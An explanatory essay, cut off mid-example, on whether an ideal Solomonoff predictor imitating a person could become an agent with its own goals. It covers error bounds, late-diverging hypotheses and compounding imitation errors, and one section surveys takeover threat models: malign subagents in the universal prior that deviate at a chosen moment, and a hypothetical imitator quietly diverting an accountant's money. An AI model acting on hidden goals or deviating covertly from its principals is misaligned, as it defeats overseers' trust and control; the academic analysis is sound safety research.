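# Solomonoff Induction and the Imitation of Human Behaviour: Would an Ideal Predictor of People Become an Agent with Its Own Goals?

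## What is Solomonoff induction, and how could it imitate a person?

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of symbols will continue. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff developed it in the early 1960s and published it in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964). It combines the older ideas of Bayes' rule, which tells a reasoner how to revise probabilities as evidence comes in, and Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. The method considers every explanation of the data that a computer program could express, gives short programs more initial weight than long ones, and moves weight toward the programs that have predicted well. No computer can carry out the full calculation. Theorists treat it as an ideal of prediction without limits on computing power, against which they can compare practical methods.

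The sequence can record anything, including what a person does, such as years of their typed replies to messages. A good predictor of that sequence can forecast the next reply, and a machine that sends the forecast reply without waiting for the person is imitating them. AI safety researchers disagree about how such an imitator would behave in the long run. Some expect it to act much as the person would, while others argue that such powerful prediction could produce behaviour that serves goals the person never had. Much of the disagreement depends on how the method distributes weight among explanations.

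### Predicting one symbol at a time

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes the basic task as predicting a sequence of zeros and ones, one symbol at a time. At each step the predictor sees the symbols so far and gives a probability for each possible next symbol, and then the actual symbol appears. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that most inductive problems, including classification and regression, can be put in this form by encoding the data as a string.

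In this setting, a hypothesis is a probability distribution over sequences, which in practice means a rule that takes any history and returns a probability for each possible next symbol. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole sequence. Rathmanner and Hutter give two simple examples. The hypothesis that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 0.5 whatever has happened before. The hypothesis that a deck of cards is in a known order gives the next card in that order a probability of 1 and every other card 0. A hypothesis about a person has the same form. It may contain a detailed model of a brain or a crude rule of thumb, but only its probabilities matter for prediction.

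A Bayesian predictor starts with a list of hypotheses, which may be infinitely long, and gives each hypothesis h a prior weight w(h). The prior weights add up to 1. After the predictor has seen a sequence x, Bayes' rule fixes the posterior weight of each hypothesis:

w(h | x) = w(h) · h(x) / ξ(x), where ξ(x) = the sum of w(h) · h(x) over all hypotheses.

Here h(x) is the probability that hypothesis h assigned to the data, and the sum ξ(x) is the probability that the predictor as a whole assigned to them. Theorists call ξ the mixture because it forecasts the next symbol by averaging all the hypotheses' forecasts in proportion to their posterior weights, rather than picking one hypothesis.

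As an example of the rule, suppose a person answers one question a day with yes or no, and a predictor has three hypotheses. The coin-toss hypothesis gives each yes a probability of 0.5, and the steady hypothesis gives it 0.9. The switching hypothesis gives it 0.9 for the first ten answers and 0.1 from the eleventh onward. If the prior weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 respectively, the mixture's probability of a yes on the first day is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.70. The person answers yes, and the weights change as follows.

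| Hypothesis | Prior weight | Probability it gave to yes | Product | Posterior weight (product ÷ 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-toss | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.357 |
| Steady | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.514 |
| Switching | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.129 |

The coin-toss hypothesis now has less weight because it gave the observed answer a lower probability than the others did. The forecast for the second day rises to about 0.76. If the person goes on to answer yes ten times in a row, the coin-toss hypothesis's weight falls to about 0.003, and the steady hypothesis's weight reaches 0.80.

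The switching hypothesis has meanwhile doubled its weight, to 0.20. Its weight is still exactly a quarter of the steady hypothesis's, as it was at the start, because the two gave identical probabilities to everything the predictor has seen. Until they diverge, their prior weights alone determine that ratio, whether the predictor has made ten observations or, in a version where the switch comes later, ten million. A hypothesis that agrees with the truth on all the data so far but will diverge from it later is called a late-diverging hypothesis. On the eleventh day, the switching hypothesis alone lowers the mixture's forecast of a yes from about 0.90 to 0.74. If the person then answers yes again, the weight of the switching hypothesis falls below 0.03.

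### Every computable hypothesis, weighted by length

Bayesian prediction needs a list of hypotheses and their prior weights, which Bayes' rule does not supply. Sterkenburg describes an "establishment view" among Bayesian philosophers that nothing else could supply them either. On this view, rationality requires only coherent probabilities and correct updating, and the starting point is an assumption that works in some circumstances and fails in others. Solomonoff proposed a starting point broad enough to serve for nearly any problem. Vitányi, in *A General System for Machine Learning*, describes the result as a single "universal" distribution that can replace any computable prior and give almost the same predictions.

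Solomonoff's list contains every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another, and no general test can detect all of them in advance. The theory therefore allows semi-distributions, whose probabilities for the next symbol may add up to less than 1. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that there is no next symbol. Solomonoff's own presentation was loose on such points. According to Sterkenburg, Leonid Levin, a student of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, made the framework rigorous around 1970.

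For the prior weights, the rule is

w(h) = 2 to the power of −(length in bits of the shortest program for h).

The length of that shortest program is the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit halves the prior weight, so a hypothesis that needs ten more bits than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. In the example above, the four-to-one ratio between the steady and switching hypotheses corresponds to a gap of two bits. A real program for the switching hypothesis would probably need more than two extra bits, since it has to store the number ten and an instruction to reverse the probabilities. Rathmanner and Hutter say the rule reconciles Epicurus's maxim that one should keep every theory consistent with the observations with Occam's razor, which favours simplicity. The rule gives every computable hypothesis some prior weight, but gives most of the weight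 to simple ones.

The same predictor has a second, quite different description, based on coin flips. *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (Solomonoff, 2013), a paper from the 1980s that went online much later, describes a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, whose input is chosen by flipping a coin, with heads giving a 1 and tails a 0. Most of these random inputs do nothing of interest, but some happen to be working programs. The universal probability of a sequence x is the chance that the machine's output begins with x. To predict the next symbol, one compares the chance of x followed by 1 with the chance of x followed by 0.

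Short programs dominate this lottery because each is more likely to come up by chance. A particular 20-bit program comes up with probability 2 to the −20, and a particular 21-bit program with half that probability, so nobody has to add a preference for simplicity by hand. Rathmanner and Hutter report that the lottery and the weighted mixture agree up to a constant factor, even though every program in the lottery is deterministic and the hypotheses in the mixture may involve chance. Uncertainty about which deterministic program is running produces the same forecasts as a single random process would.

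Generating a program by coin flips is very different from generating the data that way. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* emphasizes that if every history were equally likely, the past would carry no information about the future, whereas a random program tends to produce a history with patterns in it. For example, a run of a million yeses is extremely improbable as a series of coin flips but fairly likely as the output of a random program, since a few instructions are enough to print it.

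The definition leaves open the choice of universal computer, and program length depends on the programming language. Any universal computer can run another's programs using a translator of fixed size, so changing the machine alters all complexities by at most a constant. Sterkenburg warns against taking too much comfort from this, because the constant can be arbitrarily large, and for a given finite sequence two choices of machine can assign probabilities in any ratio. Arguments about imitation often depend on which of two hypotheses has the shorter program, so the choice of machine could decide the answer.

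### Why no computer can run it

Solomonoff saw the impossibility of computing his predictor as an unavoidable result of its generality. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor can discover every describable regularity. Suppose a program forecasts yes-or-no sequences and eventually learns every computable pattern. A second program could run the first and, at each step, print an answer to which the first gave a probability of one half or less. The resulting sequence is computable, because a program prints it, yet the first program never gives the correct next answer a probability above one half. This contradicts the assumption that the first program eventually learns every computable pattern.

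Solomonoff induction can be approximated by searching for short programs that reproduce the data and stopping when time runs out. Solomonoff points out that the searcher never learns how good the approximation is, since further searching might always reveal a missed regularity. Sterkenburg adds that anyone who chooses a computable rule for when to stop searching has built an ordinary computable predictor, and Putnam's argument then applies to it. Claims about the ideal predictor are therefore claims about a limit, and they do not automatically apply to any machine that could be built. Their relevance to AI depends on how closely real systems resemble that limit.

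### From predictor to imitator

Cohen and colleagues turn the predictor into something that acts by splitting the sequence into alternating actions and observations, written a₁ o₁ a₂ o₂ a₃ o₃ … With a person at a keyboard, an observation might be a message that arrives and an action the reply. People take the first k actions, and the machine takes every action from k + 1 onward. At each turn, it computes the mixture's probability for each possible next action, given the entire history, and draws one at random according to those probabilities. The action and the observation that follows are added to the history, and the cycle repeats. Cohen and colleagues call the result a Bayesian imitation of the people who supplied the first k actions.

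The demonstrator is the person, or group of people, whose actions fill the early part of the history. The imitator is the system that acts by sampling from its predictions of what the demonstrator would do. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each next action for every possible history, including histories that never occur. The imitator's policy is the mixture's best estimate of the demonstrator's policy, which nobody can write down. In Cohen and colleagues' setup, people trust the demonstrator only to avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue.

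Because the imitator draws its actions at random from the mixture, it acts on each hypothesis roughly in proportion to that hypothesis's weight. In the yes-or-no example, if the machine answers from the eleventh question onward, the mixture gives "no" a probability of 0.26, so the machine answers "no" about one time in four. If the steady hypothesis is true, the person would have answered "no" one time in ten. Most of the excess comes from the switching hypothesis, which has a fifth of the weight even though its predictions have not yet differed from those of the steady hypothesis.

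An agent with its own goals, as the term is used here, is a system whose behaviour steers the world toward outcomes the demonstrator was not seeking. This definition concerns behaviour and assumes nothing about consciousness or desire. A wrong answer alone is not a sign of such a goal. Suppose the demonstrator is an accountant who pays a company's bills. An imitator that sometimes mistypes an amount is inaccurate, but its errors don't favour any particular outcome. An imitator that works hard to get the bills paid on time is pursuing the accountant's goal. An imitator has its own goals if its departures from the accountant's habits fit together so that, over some months, money collects in an account the accountant knew nothing about. When only a few departures look purposeful, it is hard to tell whether the imitator has its own goals.

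### Accuracy, safety and takeover

People who ask whether an ideal imitator would be dangerous often have different worries in mind, and addressing one may not address the others.

The first worry is accuracy, meaning whether the imitator's probabilities approach the demonstrator's as the data accumulate. A theorem of Solomonoff's bounds the total error when the true process is among the hypotheses. The second worry is safety, meaning whether an accurate imitation would behave acceptably. An exact imitation of a swindler will swindle people without having any goal that the swindler lacked. The third is takeover. Some of the programs in the mixture may contain goal-directed computations, which the literature calls subagents, and one of these might come to control what the imitator does. Accuracy on average would not rule this out, because a subagent that matched the demonstrator on a million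 actions and deviated on one, at a moment of its choosing, would barely change any measure of average error.

Solomonoff's 1964 paper concerned induction in general and the accuracy of its predictions. The best-known form of the takeover worry comes from a 2016 blog post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, which argued that the universal prior may be "malign". He argued that some short programs simulate whole worlds, whose intelligent inhabitants might choose outputs to influence whoever relies on the predictor. The post set off a long exchange. One of the later contributions, the essay *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, opens with the admission that its author could never make sense of the reasoning.

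*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) raises the same fear by a different argument. People plan, so a learner that imitates them well will probably acquire something like a planning process, though probably not exactly the right one. Krueger's example is a person who plans over a limited stretch of time and an imitator that infers the same style of planning without the limit. Such an imitator could have dangerous aims even though it was trained only on ordinary human decisions. Krueger was quite uncertain how much this matters and listed reasons why it might not, including that small mistakes in imitating a person may be harmless.

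The fullest reply is Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), which answers both of these arguments and four more. Cohen and Hutter note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that hardly anyone who did would accept human extinction. A machine that gained such control and accepted extinction would therefore be a very poor imitation of a person, and they conclude that anyone who predicts this outcome needs an unusually careful argument. They grant that Christiano's intelligent beings form a coherent hypothesis, and that Christiano regards the argument as only possibly correct for the AI systems people will actually build. But they dispute the prior weight of Christiano's hypothesis. A program that simulates a world, waits for intelligent life, and then has that life guess which stream of human behaviour to reproduce seems to them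 longer than a program that produces the behaviour directly.

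## How closely, and under what conditions, do its predictions approach the person's behaviour?

Solomonoff published a proof in 1978 that his predictor makes only a finite total error whenever a computable probability distribution generates the data. Program length sets the limit on that total and determines how much influence a mistaken explanation keeps until the data refute it. The theorem applies when the machine only predicts and the person takes every action, and letting the machine act raises further problems.

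### A limit on total error

Let μ stand for the probabilities that truly govern the demonstrator's actions, and suppose that μ is one of the predictor's hypotheses. The proof is short, and Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, sets it out for any Bayesian mixture. It begins with the definition of the mixture. The probability ξ(x) is a sum of terms w(h) · h(x), none of them negative, and one of the terms belongs to μ. The sum cannot be smaller than that one term:

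ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) · μ(x) for every sequence x.

Theorists call this property dominance. However long the record grows, the mixture gives it at least a fixed fraction of the probability that μ gives it. Rearranging and taking logarithms yields

log₂ [μ(x) / ξ(x)] ≤ log₂ [1 / w(μ)].

The left side is the mixture's surprise at the whole record minus the surprise of a forecaster who knew μ. An event to which a forecaster gave probability p carries a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit and a one-in-a-thousand event about ten.

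The probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term for each prediction. When μ generates the data, the average value of each term is the KL divergence at that step, meaning the expected extra surprise from using the mixture's forecast in place of μ's. Adding up the steps gives the theorem:

sum over all steps of the expected KL divergence ≤ log₂ [1 / w(μ)] = K(μ) bits,

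where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. The number of predictions does not appear on the right, so the same limit holds for ten predictions and for an endless series.

In the yes-or-no example, the steady hypothesis had a prior weight of 0.4. If it is true, the mixture's expected total loss relative to μ, over all days, is at most log₂(1/0.4), or 1.32 bits. On the eleventh day, after ten yeses, the mixture gives yes a probability of 0.74 when the true probability is 0.9, so its expected loss that day is about 0.12 bits. The total stays finite because the mixture loses bits only when its forecast differs from μ's, and the data then tend to move weight toward μ.

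### A demonstrator of 1,000 bits

Suppose the shortest program for the demonstrator is 1,000 bits long and the predictor makes a million yes-or-no forecasts. The expected KL divergence adds up to at most 1,000 bits, an average of 0.001 bits per forecast. Solomonoff stated his result in squared differences between the forecast and the true probability. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) gives his limit on their expected sum as half the natural logarithm of 1/w(μ), which here is about 347. The root-mean-square error is then at most 1.9 percentage points over a million forecasts and 0.06 points over a billion.

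The same total limits the number of large errors. A forecast that misses by 10 percentage points adds 0.01 to the sum, so on average no more than about 34,700 of the million forecasts can miss by that much, and no more than about 1,400 can miss by 50 points. These figures are averages over the person's random choices, and an unlucky run could exceed them. Hutter and Muchnik show that large overruns are very improbable when error is measured by the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. By that measure, the expected total in this example is at most 693, and the chance of exceeding 693 by 20 or more is less than one in 20,000.

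If the person's answers follow a fixed computable pattern, μ gives each actual answer a probability of 1, and a simpler argument limits the predictor's mistakes. Leike (2016) gives it in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis on idealized learners. The predictor names whichever answer it rates as likelier. Whenever that answer is wrong, the mixture gave the right one a probability of at most one half, so ξ(x) falls by at least half. By dominance, ξ(x) can never fall below w(μ), which is 2 to the −1,000, so the predictor makes at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the record. If a machine instead draws its answers at random from the forecasts, Hutter's version of the bound limits the expected number of wrong draws to 693, provided the person's real answers keep going into the record.

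When the person's choices are partly random, even a forecaster who knew μ would often guess wrong, so the useful measure is how many more mistakes the predictor makes than that forecaster. If the person always favours one answer with a probability of at least 0.9, the forecaster makes up to about 100,000 mistakes in a million guesses. One of Leike's bounds limits the predictor's extra mistakes to about 1,730.

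A thousand bits is 125 bytes, about the length of a long sentence, and a program that captured a person would surely be far longer. If it took a billion bits, the theorem would allow a total error of a billion bits. Over a million yes-or-no questions, that is no restriction, because a predictor that always gave each answer a probability of one half would have a total error of at most a million bits. On this measure, the guarantee restricts the error only once the record is long compared with the program.

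The standard bound is too pessimistic when the early data are very informative. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, give the example of a sequence that repeats one large, patternless colour image. The standard bound allows some six million errors, because specifying the image takes that many bits, yet any sensible predictor would expect a repeat after seeing a few copies. They prove a bound on expected future error that depends on the complexity of μ given the data so far, plus a usually small term for the length of the record. For a person, years of messages would reveal most of their vocabulary and tastes. But they might reveal very little about what the person would do in an emergency that has never arisen, so the predictor would still have to learn the bits that describe that behaviour.

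### Errors at a critical moment

The theorem limits the total error but not when the errors happen. In repeated independent trials, such as tosses of a biased coin, the error after n observations is typically proportional to one over the square root of n. Chernov and colleagues note that no useful estimate of this kind is possible for the universal predictor at a particular step, because it covers too wide a class of processes.

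Leike describes the convergence as fast, because the total error is finite, but also slow, because the probability that the predictor assigns to wrong outcomes in a computable sequence shrinks more slowly than any computable function. The slowness comes from hypotheses that copy the truth until step n and then do the opposite. The program for such a hypothesis needs little more than the program for the truth and a description of n. Most large numbers take many bits to describe, but some enormous ones, such as 10 to the power 100, take very few. The predictor therefore still assigns a little probability to wrong outcomes at certain steps in the very distant future, even after a long run of perfect forecasts.

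Hypotheses of this kind are late-diverging. Until such a rival h parts from μ, the ratio of their weights stays where the prior weights set it:

w(h | x) / w(μ | x) = w(h) / w(μ) = 2 to the power of (K(μ) − K(h)).

Suppose the true model of the person and one rival hold nearly all the predictor's weight. If they make the same predictions for years, and then at one critical step each assigns probability 1 to a different action, their relative weight at that step depends only on the difference in their program lengths.

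| Rival's program compared with the true one | Chance that an action drawn from the mixture is the rival's | Cost in bits at that step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits longer | about 1 in 1,050,000 | 0.0000014 |
| 10 bits longer | 1 in 1,025 | 0.0014 |
| Same length | 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 10 bits shorter | 1,024 in 1,025 | 10 |
| 20 bits shorter | all but about 1 in 1,050,000 | 20 |

Every row is consistent with the theorem. With a 1,000-bit demonstrator, the mixture could get the critical step almost certainly wrong with a loss of 20 bits, and the limit allows about fifty such failures. The rival loses all its weight once the person's real action is recorded, but by then the critical step has passed. The weights of several rivals can also add up. If a thousand rivals, each 20 bits longer than the true program, all predict the same wrong action at the same step, the mixture would give that action a probability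 of about one in a thousand.

A rival program can be shorter than the true one for ordinary reasons. For example, an accountant may have paid every invoice for ten years but would refuse one that showed signs of a fraud nobody has yet attempted. A program that pays every invoice fits the record equally well. If the refusal takes 20 extra bits to specify, the simpler program has about a million times the weight, and the predictor assigns a high probability to the accountant paying the fraudulent invoice. But if the refusal follows from a general caution that already shows in the accountant's other decisions, a program that leaves it out needs a special exception, which makes the rival longer. The weight of a malign hypothesis, whose later predictions serve some intelligent being's ends, would depend on its length in the same way.

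Rare actions pose a further problem, because two probabilities can differ very little and still have a very large ratio. Hutter and Muchnik construct a process in which the chance of a 1 at step n is 1/(2n³), so an endless run of zeros is an unremarkable outcome. Along that run, the universal predictor's probability of a 1 shrinks no faster than about 1/n². The difference between the predicted and true probabilities goes to zero, but their ratio grows without limit. If we ignore constant factors, the predictor would give a 1 at the thousandth step a probability of one in a million, when the true probability is one in two billion. If the 1 stood for a catastrophic action, the ratio would matter more than the difference.

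### Agreement about the whole future

A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, known as the merging of opinions, extends the comparison from the next action to every statement about the future. It requires that anything the predictor gives zero probability also has zero probability under μ, which dominance guarantees. Leike concludes that, for any computable μ, the largest difference between its probabilities and the universal predictor's, over all statements about the future, shrinks to zero with probability one.

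These statements can concern an unlimited stretch of time. Leike's example is "all ravens are black", which no finite number of observations could prove. A comparable statement about a person is that they will never reveal a certain password. If that statement is true, the probability the predictor assigns to it approaches 1.

Hutter gives a simple proof for a demonstrator whose behaviour follows a fixed computable pattern. The mixture's probability for the record never rises as the record gets longer and never falls below w(μ), so it converges to a positive limit. Once it is close to that limit, any further stretch of the true sequence must have a conditional probability close to 1.

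This result is compatible with the fixed ratio between a late-diverging rival and the truth, because each rival has to diverge at some step, and the person's real action then eliminates it. In the simple case where all the hypotheses are deterministic, their prior weights sum to at most 1, so the combined weight of those that have survived and will still diverge must shrink toward zero. But a rival that is 20 bits shorter than the truth and diverges at step ten million keeps its million-to-one advantage through step 9,999,999. The theorem guarantees that a machine that only watches will eventually be safe from such surprises, but no computable formula can give the step after which all the remaining rivals are negligible, because their combined weight shrinks more slowly than any computable function.

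### Is the person on the list?

The theorem assumes realizability, meaning that μ is among the hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on agents that learn about one another, restates the result with the same condition, that the data come from a computable probability distribution. The person may behave randomly, as long as the probability of each action, given the history, is computable.

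Whether people meet this condition depends on physics. Chernov and colleagues consider it mild because, they argue, all physical theories describe computable distributions. If a brain and its surroundings obey such a theory, then a person in an environment meets the condition in principle. Sterkenburg answers that this is a claim about nature, a physical version of the Church–Turing thesis, and is hard to evaluate. Natural processes might not be limited to what statisticians' computers can compute.

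The environment also affects the length of the program. If the predictor must forecast both the incoming messages and the replies, the true hypothesis must describe everyone who writes to the person, and perhaps the events they write about. A predictor that takes the messages as given and forecasts only the replies needs to model only that person.

A weaker guarantee holds without realizability. Sterkenburg shows that on every sequence, whatever produced it, the mixture's total surprise exceeds that of any listed hypothesis h by at most log₂(1/w(h)) bits. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the same limit in terms of machines, where the universal predictor's extra loss over any other machine is less than the length of the program that makes the universal computer imitate that machine. Suppose the best computable model of a person is 1,000 bits long and falls short of the truth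 by 0.0001 bits per forecast. Over a million forecasts, the predictor's expected extra surprise is at most 1,100 bits, of which 1,000 come from the model's length and 100 from its errors. The total is no longer bounded in the long run, but the average error per forecast stays small. If every computable model of the person is poor, the guarantee is of little use.

Leike analyses a case of this kind. Suppose a person answers yes or no each day, saying yes with a fixed probability whose digits no program can compute. The universal predictor never fully merges with the true distribution, because it gives probability zero to the event that the long-run frequency of yes equals exactly that number. Its forecasts of the next answer still become accurate except on a fraction of days that shrinks to zero, because there are computable probabilities arbitrarily close to the true one.

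The failure is more serious if the person sees the forecasts and always contradicts them, as the second program does in Putnam's argument. The universal predictor's forecasts are not computable, so the person's behaviour would not follow any computable rule, and the theorem would not apply. Ordinary people have no access to an ideal predictor, but the example shows that realizability can fail because of how people use a forecast, even if nothing about the people themselves is uncomputable.

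### The choice of machine, and the exceptional sequences

The total error stays finite whichever universal machine defines program length. Leike notes that the predictor succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of machine, but that no guarantee about a finite record holds for every machine. The choice matters greatly for the late-diverging rival. On one machine, the rival's program might be 20 bits longer than the true one. Another machine might have the rival's odd behaviour as a built-in command, which could make the rival's program 20 bits shorter than the true one. The convergence theorem holds for both predictors, but the first would almost never follow the rival at the critical step, while the second almost always would.

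Sterkenburg also argues that the convergence theorem does not support Occam's razor, because it gives no reason to think that simple hypotheses are more often true. The proof uses only dominance, which any set of positive prior weights provides, so a predictor that favoured complicated hypotheses would also converge. Defenders of the simplicity weighting can reply that it gives a low bound on error for simple processes, which is useful if the world is simple. Sterkenburg objects that the simplicity of the world is itself an assumption. In imitation, what happens at a critical step depends on the prior weights, and convergence does not show that those weights are good.

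The forecasts are also guaranteed to converge only "with probability one", which means that the sequences on which they fail have a combined probability of zero under μ. For at least some universal predictors, these exceptions include sequences that look normal, although mathematicians had hoped to prove that they were all visibly abnormal, like an endless run of heads from a fair coin. By the standard definition, due to the logician Per Martin-Löf, a sequence looks normal if it passes every effective statistical test of randomness. Hutter and Muchnik constructed a universal predictor and a Martin-Löf random sequence of coin tosses on which its forecasts do not converge to one half.

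Saarinen's (2025) master's thesis, *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, describes a later result by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that every universal mixture has some random sequence of coin tosses on which its forecasts fail to converge. Saarinen extends results of this type to other computable processes, provided the probability of each symbol always stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. These results are consistent with Solomonoff's, because the probability that a person's behaviour follows one of these sequences is zero. However, the predictor may still fail on a particular record even if that record passes every statistical test.

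### Computable approximations

Anyone who builds a predictor has to use a computable method instead of the ideal one. Supporters of Solomonoff induction often call the ideal a gold standard that practical methods should approach. Sterkenburg doubts that this advice has much content. For any computable prediction method, one can choose a universal machine and a limit on computing time that make the method count as an approximation to the ideal. Putnam also showed that no computable method keeps the property that made the ideal attractive.

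Sterkenburg also reports a dilemma that the philosopher Neth posed in 2023. When critics object that predictions depend on the choice of machine, supporters answer that all the ideal predictors eventually agree, which is correct for a computable μ because each converges to μ with probability one. When critics object that the ideal is uncomputable, supporters answer that one can approximate it. Neth argues that they cannot give both answers. Two computable approximations may fail on different patterns, so their forecasts may never converge, even on data from a computable source. The choice of machine or cut-off may then make a permanent difference.

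One reply is that the approximations are only tools for calculating the ideal predictor's probabilities, so any disagreement between them is a calculation error. That works if someone can actually hold those probabilities as beliefs, but a physical machine acts on the numbers it has calculated, so its behaviour will depend on which approximation its builders chose. A second reply is to fix one universal machine and measure how far an approximation is from that machine's mixture. This gives "approximation" a definite meaning and partly answers Sterkenburg, though someone still has to justify the choice of machine.

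Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, follow this second approach. They consider a computable or uncomputable predictor whose forecasts cost at most η extra bits in total, on data drawn from the mixture itself, and ask how well it predicts a particular process μ. Its total squared error is at most a constant times

log₂ [1 / w(μ)] + η / w(μ).

The first term is the familiar one, but the second can be enormous. For a 1,000-bit demonstrator, w(μ) is 2 to the −1,000, and dividing a billionth of a bit by that number gives a figure with more than 290 digits. Li and Teng prove that the second term is unavoidable in the worst case. They take an opening stretch of data to which the mixture assigns a very low probability, and replace the forecasts that follow it with coin tosses. If that probability is 2 to the −30, an approximation with η equal to 0.01 bits can make more than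 ten million worthless forecasts in a row after the opening. These forecasts hardly affect the average over all data, but the approximation will always make them for a person whose record begins with that opening.

The guarantee is much better on average. If the processes to predict come up as often as their prior weights suggest, Li and Teng show that the approximation adds only a constant multiple of η to the error. For cases in between, where no process is more than C times as common in use as under the prior, they show that the average error is at most a constant times log₂ C + Cη. With η at 0.0001 bits and C at 1,000, the Cη term, which comes from the approximation, is only 0.1. A single person is a very rare process under a prior that covers every computable sequence, so C could be astronomically large for a machine that imitates one person. It would be far smaller under a prior that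 already gave most of its weight to human behaviour.

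## What changes when the predictions are carried out as actions?

The convergence theorem limits the average error over the histories that the person would produce. Once a machine acts in the person's place, its own actions enter the history and may lead to situations the person would have avoided. Suppose an accountant has not paid any invoice twice in ten years. If a machine imitating the accountant pays one twice, it will soon receive a letter about a refund, and the record has no example of the accountant answering such a letter. The machine's reply is therefore more likely to be wrong than its earlier actions were, and it may lead to a situation even less like those in the record.

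Acting also creates two problems that can arise even in familiar situations. A predictor may treat its own actions as evidence about the person and so confirm its own mistakes. It also becomes part of the world it is predicting, so its hypotheses may no longer include the true one.

### How errors compound

Researchers in imitation learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems on demonstrations, have long known that a learner's errors can compound. For example, a self-driving car drifts slightly towards the edge of the road, sees a view that appears in no human driver's recordings, and steers worse as a result. Ross and Bagnell (2010) gave the classical analysis in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a task lasts T steps, and the learner makes a mistake with probability e at each step in situations from the demonstrator's episodes. It makes Te mistakes per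 episode on average if it only predicts, but the expected number can grow as T²e if it acts. This is because it has a probability e of making its first mistake at each step, and in the worst case it then gets every later step wrong.

If a learner has a 0.001 chance of error at each step and only predicts, it makes 0.1 mistakes on average in a 100-step episode. If it acts and never recovers from its first mistake, it makes about 4.9. In a 1,000-step episode, the averages are 1 and about 368. Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several episodes and gradually shifting control from the demonstrator's policy to the learned one, so that the learner encounters the consequences of its own errors while the demonstrator can still correct them.

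Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth depends heavily on how the learner measures its errors. They studied behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, which fits a policy to recorded actions as an ordinary prediction problem. The older analysis counted wrong actions. Foster and colleagues used the logarithmic loss, which is the surprise of each recorded action and the same measure that appears in the convergence theorem. If the demonstrator follows a fixed rule without randomness, and that rule is one of N policies on the learner's list, then with probability at least 1 − δ

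the imitator's shortfall in expected reward ≤ 8R · ln(2N/δ) / n,

where n is the number of recorded episodes and R is the range of the total reward in an episode. The length of the episode does not appear. With 2 to the power of 1,000 policies, a million recorded episodes and δ at 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.6% of R.

The proof compares whole episodes instead of single steps. The imitator and the demonstrator produce the same history until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree at some point in an episode is the same whichever of them is acting. An imitator that rarely disagrees with the demonstrator during an episode will therefore rarely reach unfamiliar situations.

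Several conditions limit this result. If every step earns a reward, R grows with T, so the shortfall grows linearly. If the learner must find a separate rule for each step, N grows so quickly that the shortfall is quadratic again. It can also be quadratic when the demonstrator acts partly at random. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that the shortfall did not grow with the length of the episode.

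The demonstrator's policy must also be on the list. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when it is not, any method that adds up a separate loss for each step can choose a policy much further from the demonstrator's than the best one available. The squared Hellinger distance, measured over whole episodes, can grow by a factor of about the number of steps. For example, if the best available policy is at a distance of 0.0001, ordinary behaviour cloning may choose one at roughly 0.1 for 1,000-step episodes, ignoring constant factors. A method that compares whole episodes can avoid this growth, but the only one they found for the general case needs impractical amounts of computing.

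Errors can compound much faster when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that they can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and that longer demonstrations do not help. If an error of one millionth doubled at each step, it would exceed one after twenty steps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes the problem as milder when actions come from a discrete set, as the symbols of a universal predictor do.

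Comparing whole episodes also gives a bound for the universal predictor, provided the surroundings respond to an action in the same way whether the person or the machine takes it. The KL divergence between the person's future and the machine's is then the total error the predictor would still have made in predicting the person's actions if it had gone on watching. If this total is D nats, Pinsker's inequality implies that the probability of any event, over the whole future, differs between the two by at most the square root of D/2. With 0.02 nats left, the difference is at most 10 percentage points.

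The total error is finite, so the remaining error shrinks toward zero as the record grows. A long enough record would therefore make it safe, in this sense, to let the machine take over. But nobody can compute how long the record must be. A single rival hypothesis that is 20 bits shorter than the truth and diverges from it late could leave 20 bits of error, far too much for the inequality to be useful.

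### Learning from one's own actions

That calculation fails if the person acts on information the machine lacks, because the same action may then lead to different results depending on who takes it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A predictor watches many rounds without knowing where the prize is. It correctly predicts that the expert will open each box half the time and always find the prize.

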